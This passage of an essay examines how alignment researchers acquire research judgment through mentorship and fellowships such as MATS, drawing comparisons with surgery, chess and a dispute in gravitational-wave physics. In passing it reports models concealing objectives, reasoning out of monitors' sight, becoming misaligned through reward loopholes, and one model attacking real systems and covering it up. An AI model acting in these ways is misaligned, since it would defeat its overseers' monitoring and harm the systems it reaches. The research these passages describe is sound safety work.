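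A coach may be more useful for deciding what to work on. Botvinnik advised players who were weak in the endgame, when few pieces are left, to study more endgames and steer their practice games towards them. A player can follow this advice only if she knows the endgame is her weakness, and she can easily miss that if she reviews her wins instead of her losses. An engine can mark every bad move in fifty games without showing her that most of them came from the same misunderstanding. A coach can point this out, as Gserper did with his student's knight. Debatin and colleagues' results suggest that individual guidance of this kind makes practice more productive, while Burgoyne and colleagues found no sign that lessons in general do so. Both could be right if many coaches spend their lessons correcting moves.

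Even this is a narrower kind of judgment than a researcher needs. A chess player always knows what the question is, because she has to choose a move in the position in front of her. A researcher also has to decide whether a question is worth three years of work, and no engine could grade that decision.

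## How alignment researchers are trained by mentors now

People who want to get better at choosing research problems usually look for a mentor who seems good at it. In alignment, this mostly means a fellowship of a few months. At least one researcher has also tried something closer to a traditional apprenticeship and gave a frank account of the results.

### One mentor and one apprentice

In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth announced that he had taken on an apprentice to test his ideas about training. He thought that many important skills are so ingrained that the people who have them wouldn't think to mention them. A learner has to pick these up by watching, trying and getting feedback, ideally every day.

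He also thought that hiring could not replace training. Suppose a good researcher needs four unrelated skills, and one applicant in ten has any given one. Only one applicant in 10,000 will have all four, and requiring a fifth skill makes that one in 100,000, whereas teaching a fifth skill adds only the time it takes to teach it. In practice skills tend to go together, so selection works somewhat better than this, but the argument is sound if the job requires many skills.

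The apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school and had a PhD in operations research. Wentworth had planned to choose at random among people with basic technical skills and a compatible personality, so that he could repeat the experiment if it worked. Then Aysajan posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, asking whether anyone wanted an apprentice, and Wentworth took him on. Wentworth acknowledged that few people would be bold enough to post such a request.

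Wentworth and Aysajan mostly avoided alignment, because Wentworth thought it too hard a subject to practise on. He believed the skills for working on badly understood problems carry over from one field to another. Aysajan looked for systems other than probability that satisfied the assumptions of a theorem about probability. He was also to read through lists of unsolved problems and choose 10 to 20 to work on. They also discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies.

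Wentworth set no measure of success because he expected a good result to be obvious. When someone later asked how the mentoring had gone, he said he didn't think the practice loop "ever really properly got going". He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom to choose problems, and now thought he should have assigned them at first and worked on problem choice later. He had also taught technical material before the more basic skill of thinking of typical concrete examples, and didn't realise until late that Aysajan lacked it.

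Wentworth's work with one apprentice, Aysajan, can't show whether apprenticeship works, because it had no measure and no comparison. It is more informative about the hidden skills. Wentworth noticed gaps while working with Aysajan, then wrote exercises to address them. He could put at least some of what he had expected to pass on by demonstration into written instructions, once he had seen somebody struggle without it. This supports the weak reading of Polanyi and suggests that mentors need a learner to find out what they themselves know.

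### MATS and the laboratories' fellowships

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and it moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Around 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly 5% got an offer. In winter 2023–24, 15% of 429 applicants got in.

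According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the winter 2027 programme will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and get $1,600 a week, housing, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. They should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. Mentors often give more time. In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow told MATS that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three.

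MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week and ask what is holding up their projects. These meetings save mentors time and give fellows someone to talk to who isn't judging them. MATS found that fellows sometimes hid difficulties from their mentors, who help decide whether fellows can continue. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on what the fellows had said. An attending surgeon has less need for a go-between because she can see when a resident is in trouble.

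AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic announced a pilot in 2024 for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have since taken part. OpenAI's pilot began in September 2026.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then possibly 6 or 12 months more | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Expected output | A research plan, then a presentation | Public work, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

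Anthropic's list of its fellows' projects includes some well-known work. In one project, fellows found that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model could pick up that model's preference for owls.

Fellows do real research, but they may not see much of their mentors' own work. OpenAI (2026) gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public tools. These limits are understandable for temporary staff, but they mean that a fellow may hear her mentor's opinion of her project every week without ever watching him make decisions about his own.

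Mentors also make many of the largest decisions. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. At MATS in 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped the fellow's choice of project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. Wentworth's experience suggests that this is right for beginners. But if a fellow's paper turns out well, the mentor may deserve most of the credit for choosing the problem.

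### Twelve weeks and five years

A MATS fellow works 480 hours in the twelve-week main programme. An American surgical resident working the maximum of 80 hours a week works that many in the first six weeks of a five-year residency. The difference in mentoring is even greater. At two hours a week, a fellow gets 24 hours of a mentor's attention over the programme, whereas an attending surgeon is usually in the operating room throughout a resident's operation.

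The extension narrows the gap. MATS (2026) estimates that about 75% of fellows continue into it and that it makes up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Someone who stays for the full extra year works about 2,560 hours, which a resident would work in 32 weeks.

MATS practises a form of graduated responsibility. MATS's *Summer 2026* promises "increasing independence throughout the program", and MATS expects fellows in the extension to work with high autonomy. To enter the extension, fellows need their mentor's endorsement and good grades from reviewers who don't know whose work it is. About 80% of those who apply get in. Moving into the extension is one large step, whereas an attending surgeon decides how much to hand over at each operation and can take back control within seconds.

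The comparison with residency fits less well for people who already know how to do research. In 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had a PhD or were working on one, and for them the fellowship was more like the extra training some surgeons take after residency. But 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and for them three months, or even fifteen, is a short apprenticeship.

### Learning to predict the mentor

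Neel Nanda, who supervises fellows at MATS, gave advice in 2025 on how to make the most of so little time. He thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent helps, and he compares learning it to training a neural network, because intuition starts out poor and improves with examples. But researchers get these examples slowly. They may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months or years to learn whether the project was a good idea.

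Nanda sees a mentor as a source of labelled examples, the machine learning term for examples that come with the right answer attached. The researcher whose model had stopped admitting its mistakes could use her mentor this way. Before their meeting, she writes down whether she expects him to tell her to pursue the result, and why. If she expected him to dismiss it but he tells her to spend a week on it, she asks what he noticed that she didn't. She then explains his reasoning back to him in her own words until he agrees that she has understood it. Nanda considers this paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

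She can similarly guess a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading it, much as a chess player covers the page to guess the next move. But journals publish few failures, so papers would lead her to overestimate how often ideas work.

The method would give her far more practice than her own project. With three predictions at each weekly meeting, she would collect 36 labelled examples in twelve weeks. Her project would give her perhaps one verdict on a choice of problem, probably after the fellowship had ended.

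But the labels are only the mentor's opinions. If she predicts 30 of the 36 correctly, she has learned to think like him, which is useful only if he is usually right. Nanda calls experienced researchers "often fantastic (though not flawless!)" and thinks his own intuitions have a decent hit rate, but he gives no count. A chess player who doubts an annotator can play out the moves. The researcher could at least record her own view alongside her mentor's, and check a year or two later who was right about the projects that somebody carried out. Nanda recommends a similar habit for a researcher's own projects, because in his experience people become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are good.

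He advises beginners to first learn skills that give quick feedback, such as coding, running experiments and interpreting results, and to rely on others to choose problems. Wentworth came to much the same view after trying the opposite order. AI agents now do some of this work, which could speed up beginners' practice or leave them with less of it.

### What the programmes have measured

The most direct evidence that judgment improves comes from fellows' self-ratings. At the beginning and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows to rate their research taste out of 10. A 3 meant they often weren't sure when to abandon a direction, a 5 that they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions on their own. The average rating rose by 1.35 points for research taste, 1.53 for technical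 skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field.

An increase of 1.35 is almost half the distance from a 5 to an 8, and the ordering is plausible, since knowledge is easier to gain in ten weeks than judgment. But the scale depends heavily on how confident people feel about working alone, and confidence can be misplaced, as Kahneman's was about his officer candidates. People who have spent ten weeks trying to improve also tend to believe that they have. Some fellows' ratings fell, and MATS thinks this may be because they had learned how much they didn't know. If so, a lower score could be a sign of better judgment.

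Mentors in the same cohort rated their fellows' taste only once, halfway through, so their scores, which averaged 7.2 out of 10, can't show any change. MATS (2026) analysed ratings from four later cohorts, in which mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but no longer taste. It found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all four, and that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation.

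In 2023–24, mentors also predicted that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, and that 41% could get an offer from an AI laboratory's safety team. Comparing these predictions with what each fellow went on to do would show how well mentors judge learners. Researchers have tried to make a similar comparison with surgeons' ratings of residents.

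Publications are easier to count. MATS credits its fellows with more than 215 in four years, which other researchers have cited over 17,000 times. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In an earlier job advertisement, Anthropic reported that over 80% had produced papers, but more recent fellows may have had less time, or the company may have counted differently. These figures show that fellows can finish research that other people find useful, which is worth a lot to the field. They give little evidence of whether anyone's judgment improved, especially where the mentor supplied the idea.

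Comparing cohorts doesn't help much either. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows had published in a cohort that had about two years to do so, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had about six months. The extra time probably explains most of that gap. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' previous publications, that score was the best single predictor of whether they published after the program.

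Jobs are slightly better evidence. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full time, and an offer made after watching someone work for four months means more than one made after an interview. Still, it shows only that the fellows were good by the end, not that the fellowship made them better, and an employer may want a reliable engineer as much as someone with taste. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field, but many were already heading there. Of the 2023–24 fellows, 37% said that without MATS they would most likely have spent the winter on alignment research anyway, usually without a mentor.

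MATS has also asked alumni what they gained from the programme. Of the 123 who answered a survey in 2025, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills. That was the most common answer, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, so answers about getting a job outnumbered those about skill by more than two to one. In an earlier survey, which Richards summarised, 72 alumni replied, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In both surveys, alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to reply.

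The average improvement in fellows' judgment may be a poor measure of a programme's value. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of its impact. If so, a programme could be extremely valuable even if it did very little for the typical fellow's judgment. It could also improve everyone's judgment a little but miss the one person who would have had the most impact.

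### Training or picking winners

Selection could explain nearly all of this, as it could for the students of Nobel laureates. A programme that takes one applicant in twenty should have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS has been open about how much it relies on selection. In 2024 it wrote that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Of the fellows it had just admitted, 40% had perfect scores on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants.

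Training and selection are especially hard to separate in Nanda's part of MATS. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem. Around 32 of them would then do five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week project in pairs, and the eight or so with the best projects would go on to twelve weeks under his supervision. This is a faster version of Halsted's pyramid. The roughly one in four who reach the last stage have had good training, but they were also selected for doing better than the others at the same kind of work.

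MATS's data seem at first to count against the sceptic's view that fellows succeed because of who they were when they arrived. If that were so, their applications should predict how they do. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The programming test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

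This reply is weaker than it looks because everyone in the comparison had already been selected. Height may be a poor predictor of who scores most on a professional basketball team, even if it strongly affects who makes the team. Mentors' ratings are also noisy, and some of the unexplained variation must come from luck in which projects fellows got.

Wentworth has a better reply, which is that selection can't find people with every skill because hardly anyone has them all. A programme can select for the skills that are hardest to teach and then teach the rest. That is probably what happens at MATS, where many fellows arrive as strong programmers with little experience of alignment research. This doesn't settle whether programmes should select for research judgment or teach it. MATS now tests some applicants' research taste before admitting them, which makes sense if taste is hard to teach,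 but also if mentors prefer to start with people who already have some.

The distinction matters because mentors have other work to do. In 2023–24, 74% said mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have worked on. If fellowships mainly identify good people, a trial of a few weeks might provide most of the benefit and take much less of the mentors' time. If they mainly train people, twelve weeks may be too short.

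MATS could measure its effect by drawing lots for some of its places. It put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026, and its own analysis describes fine ranking among the best applicants as "largely guesswork", so a lottery among those near the cut-off would do little harm to its selection. If 30 applicants won places and 30 lost the draw in each of three cohorts, MATS would have 90 people in each group after a year. That is enough to detect a difference if 75% of one group and 50% of the other later worked in the field, but not enough to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points. Some of those who lost the draw would join another fellowship, which would make MATS's effect look smaller. To learn about judgment as well as careers, MATS would need to give both groups the same test of research taste a year or so later.

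## How the conditions of alignment research differ from those of the older fields

The table compares the older cases with alignment research on the six conditions for learning good judgment. Alignment has two rows because researchers can test a method on today's models but not yet on much more capable systems.

| | Agreed test of success | Feedback delay | Repetitions | Proven masters | Stable subject | Real work for learners |
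|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Yes: the beam burns concrete | Seconds, once built | A few lasers | Yes: anyone with a working laser | Yes | Yes |
| Sapphire measurement | Yes: a long ring-down is hard to get by accident | Under an hour a run | Dozens of runs | Yes, after years of doubt | Yes, for about 20 years | Yes |
| Laureates' laboratories | Partly: prizes and citations | Years or decades | A handful of big choices | Partly | Partly | Yes |
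| Surgical residency | Yes, for complications | Seconds from the attending, weeks from the patient | Dozens of each common operation | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, in steps |
| Robotic surgery | Yes, for complications | As in residency | Often far fewer | Few at first | New tools, same anatomy | Often very little |
| Chess | Yes: the result of the game | Seconds, with an engine | Thousands of positions | Yes: ratings | Yes | Yes: their own games |
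| Alignment: experiments on present models | Partly | Hours to months | Dozens, perhaps more with AI agents | Some, for particular skills | No | Yes |
| Alignment: whether a method will hold for much more capable systems | No | Unknown, perhaps years | None | None | No | Yes, but nobody can score it |

Surgery is listed as having an agreed test because nobody disputes that a death or a leak is bad, although one resident's figures are too small to show much. Laureates are listed as only partly proven because a prize shows that someone did outstanding work, but many people whose work was as good never win one. Chess is listed as stable because its rules are the same, even though engines have changed how people open a game. Botvinnik's bishop move of 1963 would therefore be just as bad today.

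Experiments on present models only partly have a clear test of success, because researchers know the right answer mainly when they have arranged it themselves. One example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to put a model's internal activity into words, and another copy to rebuild the activity from that description. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a readable description could still be false. But AI agents given these descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers could score these investigations because they knew what they had put into the model.

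In 2009 neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted emotion. The error came from running many comparisons without correcting for chance. Alignment researchers can run a similar test on a network whose connections are still random, and which has therefore learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of such networks. Any account of what these networks have learned must be wrong, so a mentor who approves of an explanation because it sounds right is giving very weak feedback.

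Much everyday work falls between these two cases. The researcher whose model had stopped admitting its mistakes is working with an ordinary model that nobody rigged, and has no list of what is going on inside it.

The last row of the table is bleak almost by definition, because nobody can yet have a record of aligning a system much more capable than today's.

### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

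Physicists once spent years in a similar position: they had skilled people and real instruments but no agreed test. Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, built the first working detector of gravitational waves, an aluminium bar that a passing wave should set ringing faintly. Other disturbances also make a bar ring, so he put two bars far apart and counted how often both signals rose above a threshold at the same moment. Some coincidences would happen by chance, but an excess over that number might mean waves. In the late 1960s he began to report an excess, at about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory.

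Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves to find or the new detectors didn't work. A physicist would like to judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether strong waves are reaching the Earth, which is what everyone built the detectors to learn. Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress, and says in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018) that the argument over whose experiments were good can in principle go on forever.

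Collins says of TEA lasers that there was "never any doubt about when one was working", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. The builders also knew from the start that such a laser could work, whereas nobody knew what a working gravitational wave detector ought to find.

The argument over Weber ended around 1975 for almost everyone but Weber and his supporters. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, thinks the negative results alone could not have ended it, because a physicist who found nothing could always blame his own lack of skill. Richard Garwin was then the first to publish an outright rejection of Weber's claims, and others seemed to follow. In Collins's account, a few determined scientists got the rest to agree on which experiments were competent.

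Allan Franklin, of the University of Colorado, thinks ordinary checks were enough. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), he counts six experiments that failed to find Weber's gravity waves. The groups had exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed each other's results. Weber preferred a different method of processing the signal, so they tried it on their own data and still found nothing. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to check that they would notice a real signal. Their own method detected the pulses, but Weber's missed them, whether he or his critics used it.

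Weber had made mistakes too. He admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been recorded four hours apart. Early on, his events had peaked once a day, when the bars pointed towards the centre of the galaxy, and this had made people take them seriously. But gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so there should have been two peaks a day, and the pattern later vanished.

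Collins replies that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrical test pulses as a good stand-in for gravitational waves. He also says that Franklin misreads him, since he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

Franklin is more convincing on whether physicists had good reason to reject Weber's claim. If an analysis finds simultaneous events in recordings made four hours apart, it can find events that aren't there, and we can see that without deciding who is the better experimenter. Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that judgments of competence are "the only way to distinguish between conflicting results" in new research, but "only" seems too strong for this case.

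But Collins is right that a calibration is only as good as its stand-in. Franklin himself thinks the gravitational wave case is unusual in physics, because in most experiments the stand-in is uncontroversial.

Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a test case is an adequate stand-in for the real problem. A model trained to misbehave serves the same purpose as the pulses Weber's critics used to calibrate their gravitational-wave detectors. If a method catches the misbehaviour, that is good evidence that it can catch misbehaviour of that kind. It may not catch misbehaviour that arose by itself in a system better at hiding it, so a sceptic can reasonably reject the stand-in. Franklin's other checks carry over well. Researchers can share data, run each other's code and look for bugs, which will expose many claims that are wrong today. These checks help much less in showing that a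 method that works today will keep working.

A student who joined Weber in 1970 would have had an unusually distinguished master, who had more or less founded the field and whose aluminium bar was the model for nearly all later detectors of that time. The student would have seen repeated coincidences and might well have concluded that Weber's way of processing the signal was right. Weber chose an excellent problem but believed the wrong results, and a student could not easily have learned his judgment about problems without also learning his judgment about results.

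Persistence was more dangerous in Weber's laboratory than in Glasgow, where mistakes hardly ever raised the reading. An experimenter looking for coincidences can try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the biggest excess. Garwin and a colleague showed by computer simulation that this could produce a signal where there was none. Weber denied doing it, and in 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds, with an excess at each. Nobody tried to answer him, which Franklin takes as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on gravitational waves. A newcomer who read the paper would have found no published refutation, and would have had to trust the community's judgment that it wasn't worth refuting.

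The physicists eventually got their test. About half a dozen more claims followed Weber's, and all failed. Then in September 2015 two much larger instruments recorded a signal that mainstream physicists accept. Collins, who had followed the search since 1972, was convinced within days. He expects that physicists will now be able to judge an experiment's competence by its results. They waited more than 45 years for this, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. With very capable AI systems, the first clear test of a method might be a serious accident.

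### A field with few proven masters

By the mid-1970s a student could at least have chosen to work with one of Weber's critics. On the hardest problems in alignment, there may be nobody to choose. A researcher who writes under the name tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tells newcomers who wonder what alignment research is like that "there's no such thing". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

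One argument is that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution to alignment, and that the field hasn't yet stated its most important problems well, so a newcomer can't learn them from a reading list. These problems are also hard to explain, so they attract less funding and mentoring, and most people work on more tractable ones instead. The few who attempt them work in quite different ways, so an apprentice has no common practice to learn.

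By his own account, tsvibt isn't a proven master either. He spent about ten years on the hard problem, mentored people with "unknown success", and wrote the advice in a day without giving evidence for it. It would be odd to accept his view that no one should be deferred to just because he holds it. But his main claim, that the hardest problems have no proven masters, doesn't depend on his authority. Anyone who disagrees can name a master and the outcome that proved it.

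He advises mentors to keep their advice firm but very abstract, so that learners have room to find new ways of thinking. He compares such mentors to a climbing coach who suggests trying more and different methods instead of telling a climber where to put her foot. Advice like that would have been nearly useless in Glasgow, where Checkhov knew what worked and helped by shortening the thread and adding the right amount of grease. But a coach who has never seen anyone climb the wall can't point to a foothold, and abstract advice may be all he can honestly offer.

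tsvibt recommends a practice game in which the learner invents a complete plan for making a safe and useful AGI, then tries to work out why it can't succeed. He thinks beginners should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. This is a good exercise because other people can check whether an objection holds, as Botvinnik's readers could check his notes. But it gives feedback only on failure. If nobody finds a flaw in a plan, the plan may be sound, or its critics may not have been good enough.

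One commenter replied with results on present models. Researchers have found that training a model on tasks full of loopholes can misalign it, but that this doesn't happen if the training presents exploiting the loopholes as good. They have also built AI agents that audit other models. tsvibt answered that some of this is good research, and useful for showing people that AI is risky, but that it barely makes sense to call it alignment research. He compared it to ancient Greeks who hope to reach the moon and are drawing nicer sketches of it with the naked eye. Another commenter wrote that researchers at Anthropic can demonstrate phenomena, measure today's models and make conjectures about future ones, but that as far as he knew they had no theory that would justify great confidence that their techniques will extend.

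People who point to results are right that some mentors have shown real skill. Someone who repeatedly finds what a colleague has hidden in a model has passed a fair test. Whether that makes them a good guide to the harder question depends mostly on how much the next systems resemble today's. If AI changes gradually, a mentor can predict how a method will do on next year's models, check a year later, and slowly build a record, much as Checkhov did with his small predictions. If it changes abruptly, the record will be weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

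One common way to catch a model misbehaving is to read the reasoning it writes while working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings give tsvibt some support, because they show that a method can weaken from one generation of models to the next. But researchers noticed the change because they tested each generation, and a mentor who had predicted it would deserve some credit.

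### How a mentor's mistake survives

Suppose a mentor judges whether results are worth pursuing and is right six times in ten. A fellow who learns to predict his judgments perfectly will also be right six times in ten, but her notebook of predictions will show no mistakes. If she correctly disagrees with him about one of the other four, she will have to mark the disagreement as her own error, so she would be training herself to abandon correct judgments.

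In surgery or chess, a mistake shared by mentor and apprentice sooner or later has a visible result, such as a bleeding patient or a lost pawn. In laboratory science, the belief that a laser needed precise electrodes weakened when somebody used a banister rail as one and the laser fired. Where no outcome exposes the mistake, an alignment fellow keeps it, and within a few years she may pass it on to fellows of her own.

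Interpretability may have a real example. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in an image-recognition network. The network seemed to have spread its concept of a car across neurons that otherwise dealt with dogs. They took this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, studying single neurons is close to hopeless, and researchers first have to untangle the network, usually by training a second model. Much of the field came to believe this, and people worked for years on tools for untangling networks.

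In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread the evidence. As far as he can tell, no later part of the network uses the supposed hidden car. That circuit was the only one they showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

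A student who entered the field in 2021 would probably have learned in her first few weeks, as background, that networks are tangled. She would then have chosen a project on untangling them, and her mentor would have judged it by how well it did that. The project could have gone very well without ever showing her that there was less to untangle than everyone thought. Edward Churchill's safeguard for surgical residents was to give them several masters instead of one. This would have helped her only if some of those masters had doubted the original example.

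Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether such results hold for the companies' unpublished designs, though he thinks at least some of the work will transfer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic, where Shone was a fellow, offers partial support. They used single neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden in a model.

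If Cammarata is right, a mistaken reading of one example shaped researchers' sense of what makes a good problem for about seven years. Otherwise, newcomers are now learning a different mistake from someone with an excellent reputation. Even experts will find it hard to tell which is true until someone settles what it means to understand a neuron.

Learners still have reason to defer. tsvibt accepts that everyone has to defer on many questions. He worries most about the background assumptions that determine what a person investigates, because people can go for years without examining them. He also warns against questioning assumptions as a way to avoid hearing what other researchers have learned. The Glasgow group succeeded because they trusted the Russians through a year of failure. Weber deferred to nobody about his own results and kept defending them until he died in 2000.

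### Judgment trained on an earlier aim

Even a mentor who was right can become a poor guide if the field's aims change. In a statement published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey described such a change in Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly pursued a long-term aim of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had moved towards work it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

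Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Two of the best-known places to learn interpretability had therefore changed their goals within about a year.

A researcher who trained under a good mentor in 2022, when full understanding was the aim, can still use her technical skill and most of her sense of which results to believe. If she learned to distrust a neat story about a network, the dead salmon is good reason to keep doing so. Her sense of which problems to take has held up less well. She learned to value a problem if solving it would add a piece to a complete account, even of some tiny behaviour in a tiny model. Lindsey's team now also has to work out why a Claude model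 attacked real computer systems, or tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. For that, a rough tool that shows what the model was considering when it acted may be more useful than a perfect account of how it does addition, but someone trained to seek complete accounts could easily pass it over.

She also can't simply conclude that her mentor was wrong. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what has changed since then. Models misbehave in more serious ways, and their written reasoning shows less of their underlying reasoning. A complete account has also turned out to be difficult, but nobody has shown it to be impossible, and the people who attempted it may have contributed a good deal to today's tools. A surgeon whose patients keep getting infections knows that something is wrong with her work. A change of priorities is much harder to interpret, because it mixes a judgment about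 the old work with a judgment about what is needed now.

The new aims should make judgment easier to learn in one respect. If each project clearly succeeds or fails within 6 to 18 months, a researcher who takes on one at a time will see three to ten outcomes in five years. Under the old aim she might have seen none. But these outcomes only concern present models. Such work can train people well for the second-to-last row of the table while giving them hardly any practice at the last one, and tsvibt would say that they are choosing problems that are easy to study over the ones that matter.

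The field may also return to its older, more ambitious aim of understanding whole networks. Shone and Dunlap published their work on neurons ten days before Lindsey's statement, and Cammarata thinks the outlook for that aim may be far better than he had feared. A newcomer in December 2026 could hear from one good researcher that the pressing work is catching misbehaviour in current models, and from another that the older aim has just become much more promising. Both might be right, but she still has to choose a project, and a twelve-week fellowship will end long before she finds out whose advice was better.

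## Which training practices carry over to alignment research

Even in a short fellowship, a newcomer can find out whether her experiments worked and whether her explanations of them held up. Laboratory science, surgery and chess have several ways to train people in this part of the job. Some take a mentor's time, while others need only a good record of what someone tried and how it turned out.

### Reproducing a paper, with and without help

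The British laser builders visited people who had a working laser. An alignment researcher can do something similar by replicating a published result and asking the original researchers about whatever the paper leaves out.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes trying to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and he succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He emailed questions to the authors of 50 papers. Subtracting those from his totals gives the first row here:

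| | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors not contacted | 205 | 139 | 68% |
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |

Raff often wrote to authors because a paper was ambiguous or incomplete, so the last row probably shows how he did with difficult papers and no help. Authors who reply may also have methods that work and remember the details better, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder. He made every attempt himself, on papers that interested him, so another person might have got different numbers. Even so, the difference between 22 out of 26 and 1 out of 24 is very large.

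He didn't have to visit anyone. As he remembers it, he got stuck on papers because the notation was unclear, a step was missing, or an apparently minor setting mattered a lot. An author can clear up all of these problems by email. This further supports the weak reading of Polanyi, at least for software, where nobody has to judge how much grease is on a thread.

Released code has since made results easier to reproduce, but a learner who runs someone else's code can't tell which parts matter, much like a laser builder who has been given a finished laser. She will learn more by predicting what will happen when she removes a part, and then removing it.

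AI agents can now also write the code from a description. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two AI models each implement the same 66 written ideas for changing a machine-learning program. The two versions scored nearly the same for 58 of the ideas, and exactly the same for 25. Where they differed, the idea had often left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, or one model had cut the training short. So a precise description seems to be enough for small tasks from old data-science competitions. A new alignment experiment on a large model is much harder to describe completely. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one.

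An alignment result is easier to repeat with its authors' help than without it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) took a method that Samuel Marks and colleagues had used in 2025 to make a model conceal its objective, and extended it to 14 kinds of bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the method works more than once. But Marks was on the *AuditBench* team, so it can't show whether outsiders could have repeated the work from the 2025 paper alone.

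A fellowship could test this by having each new fellow spend two weeks rebuilding one of her mentor's published results without his code, writing down every question she had to ask him. She would pick up know-how, and he would learn what his paper had left out, much as Wentworth noticed skills he hadn't known he was using when he watched Aysajan struggle. She would get little practice at choosing problems, though, because her mentor had already chosen this one.

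### Four levels for a research project

The four levels of the Zwisch scale depend on who does the dangerous part of an operation. The equivalent part of a research project is deciding what to ask, which experiment could answer it, and what to believe afterwards. The levels might then look like this:

| Level | Mentor | Learner |
|---|---|---|
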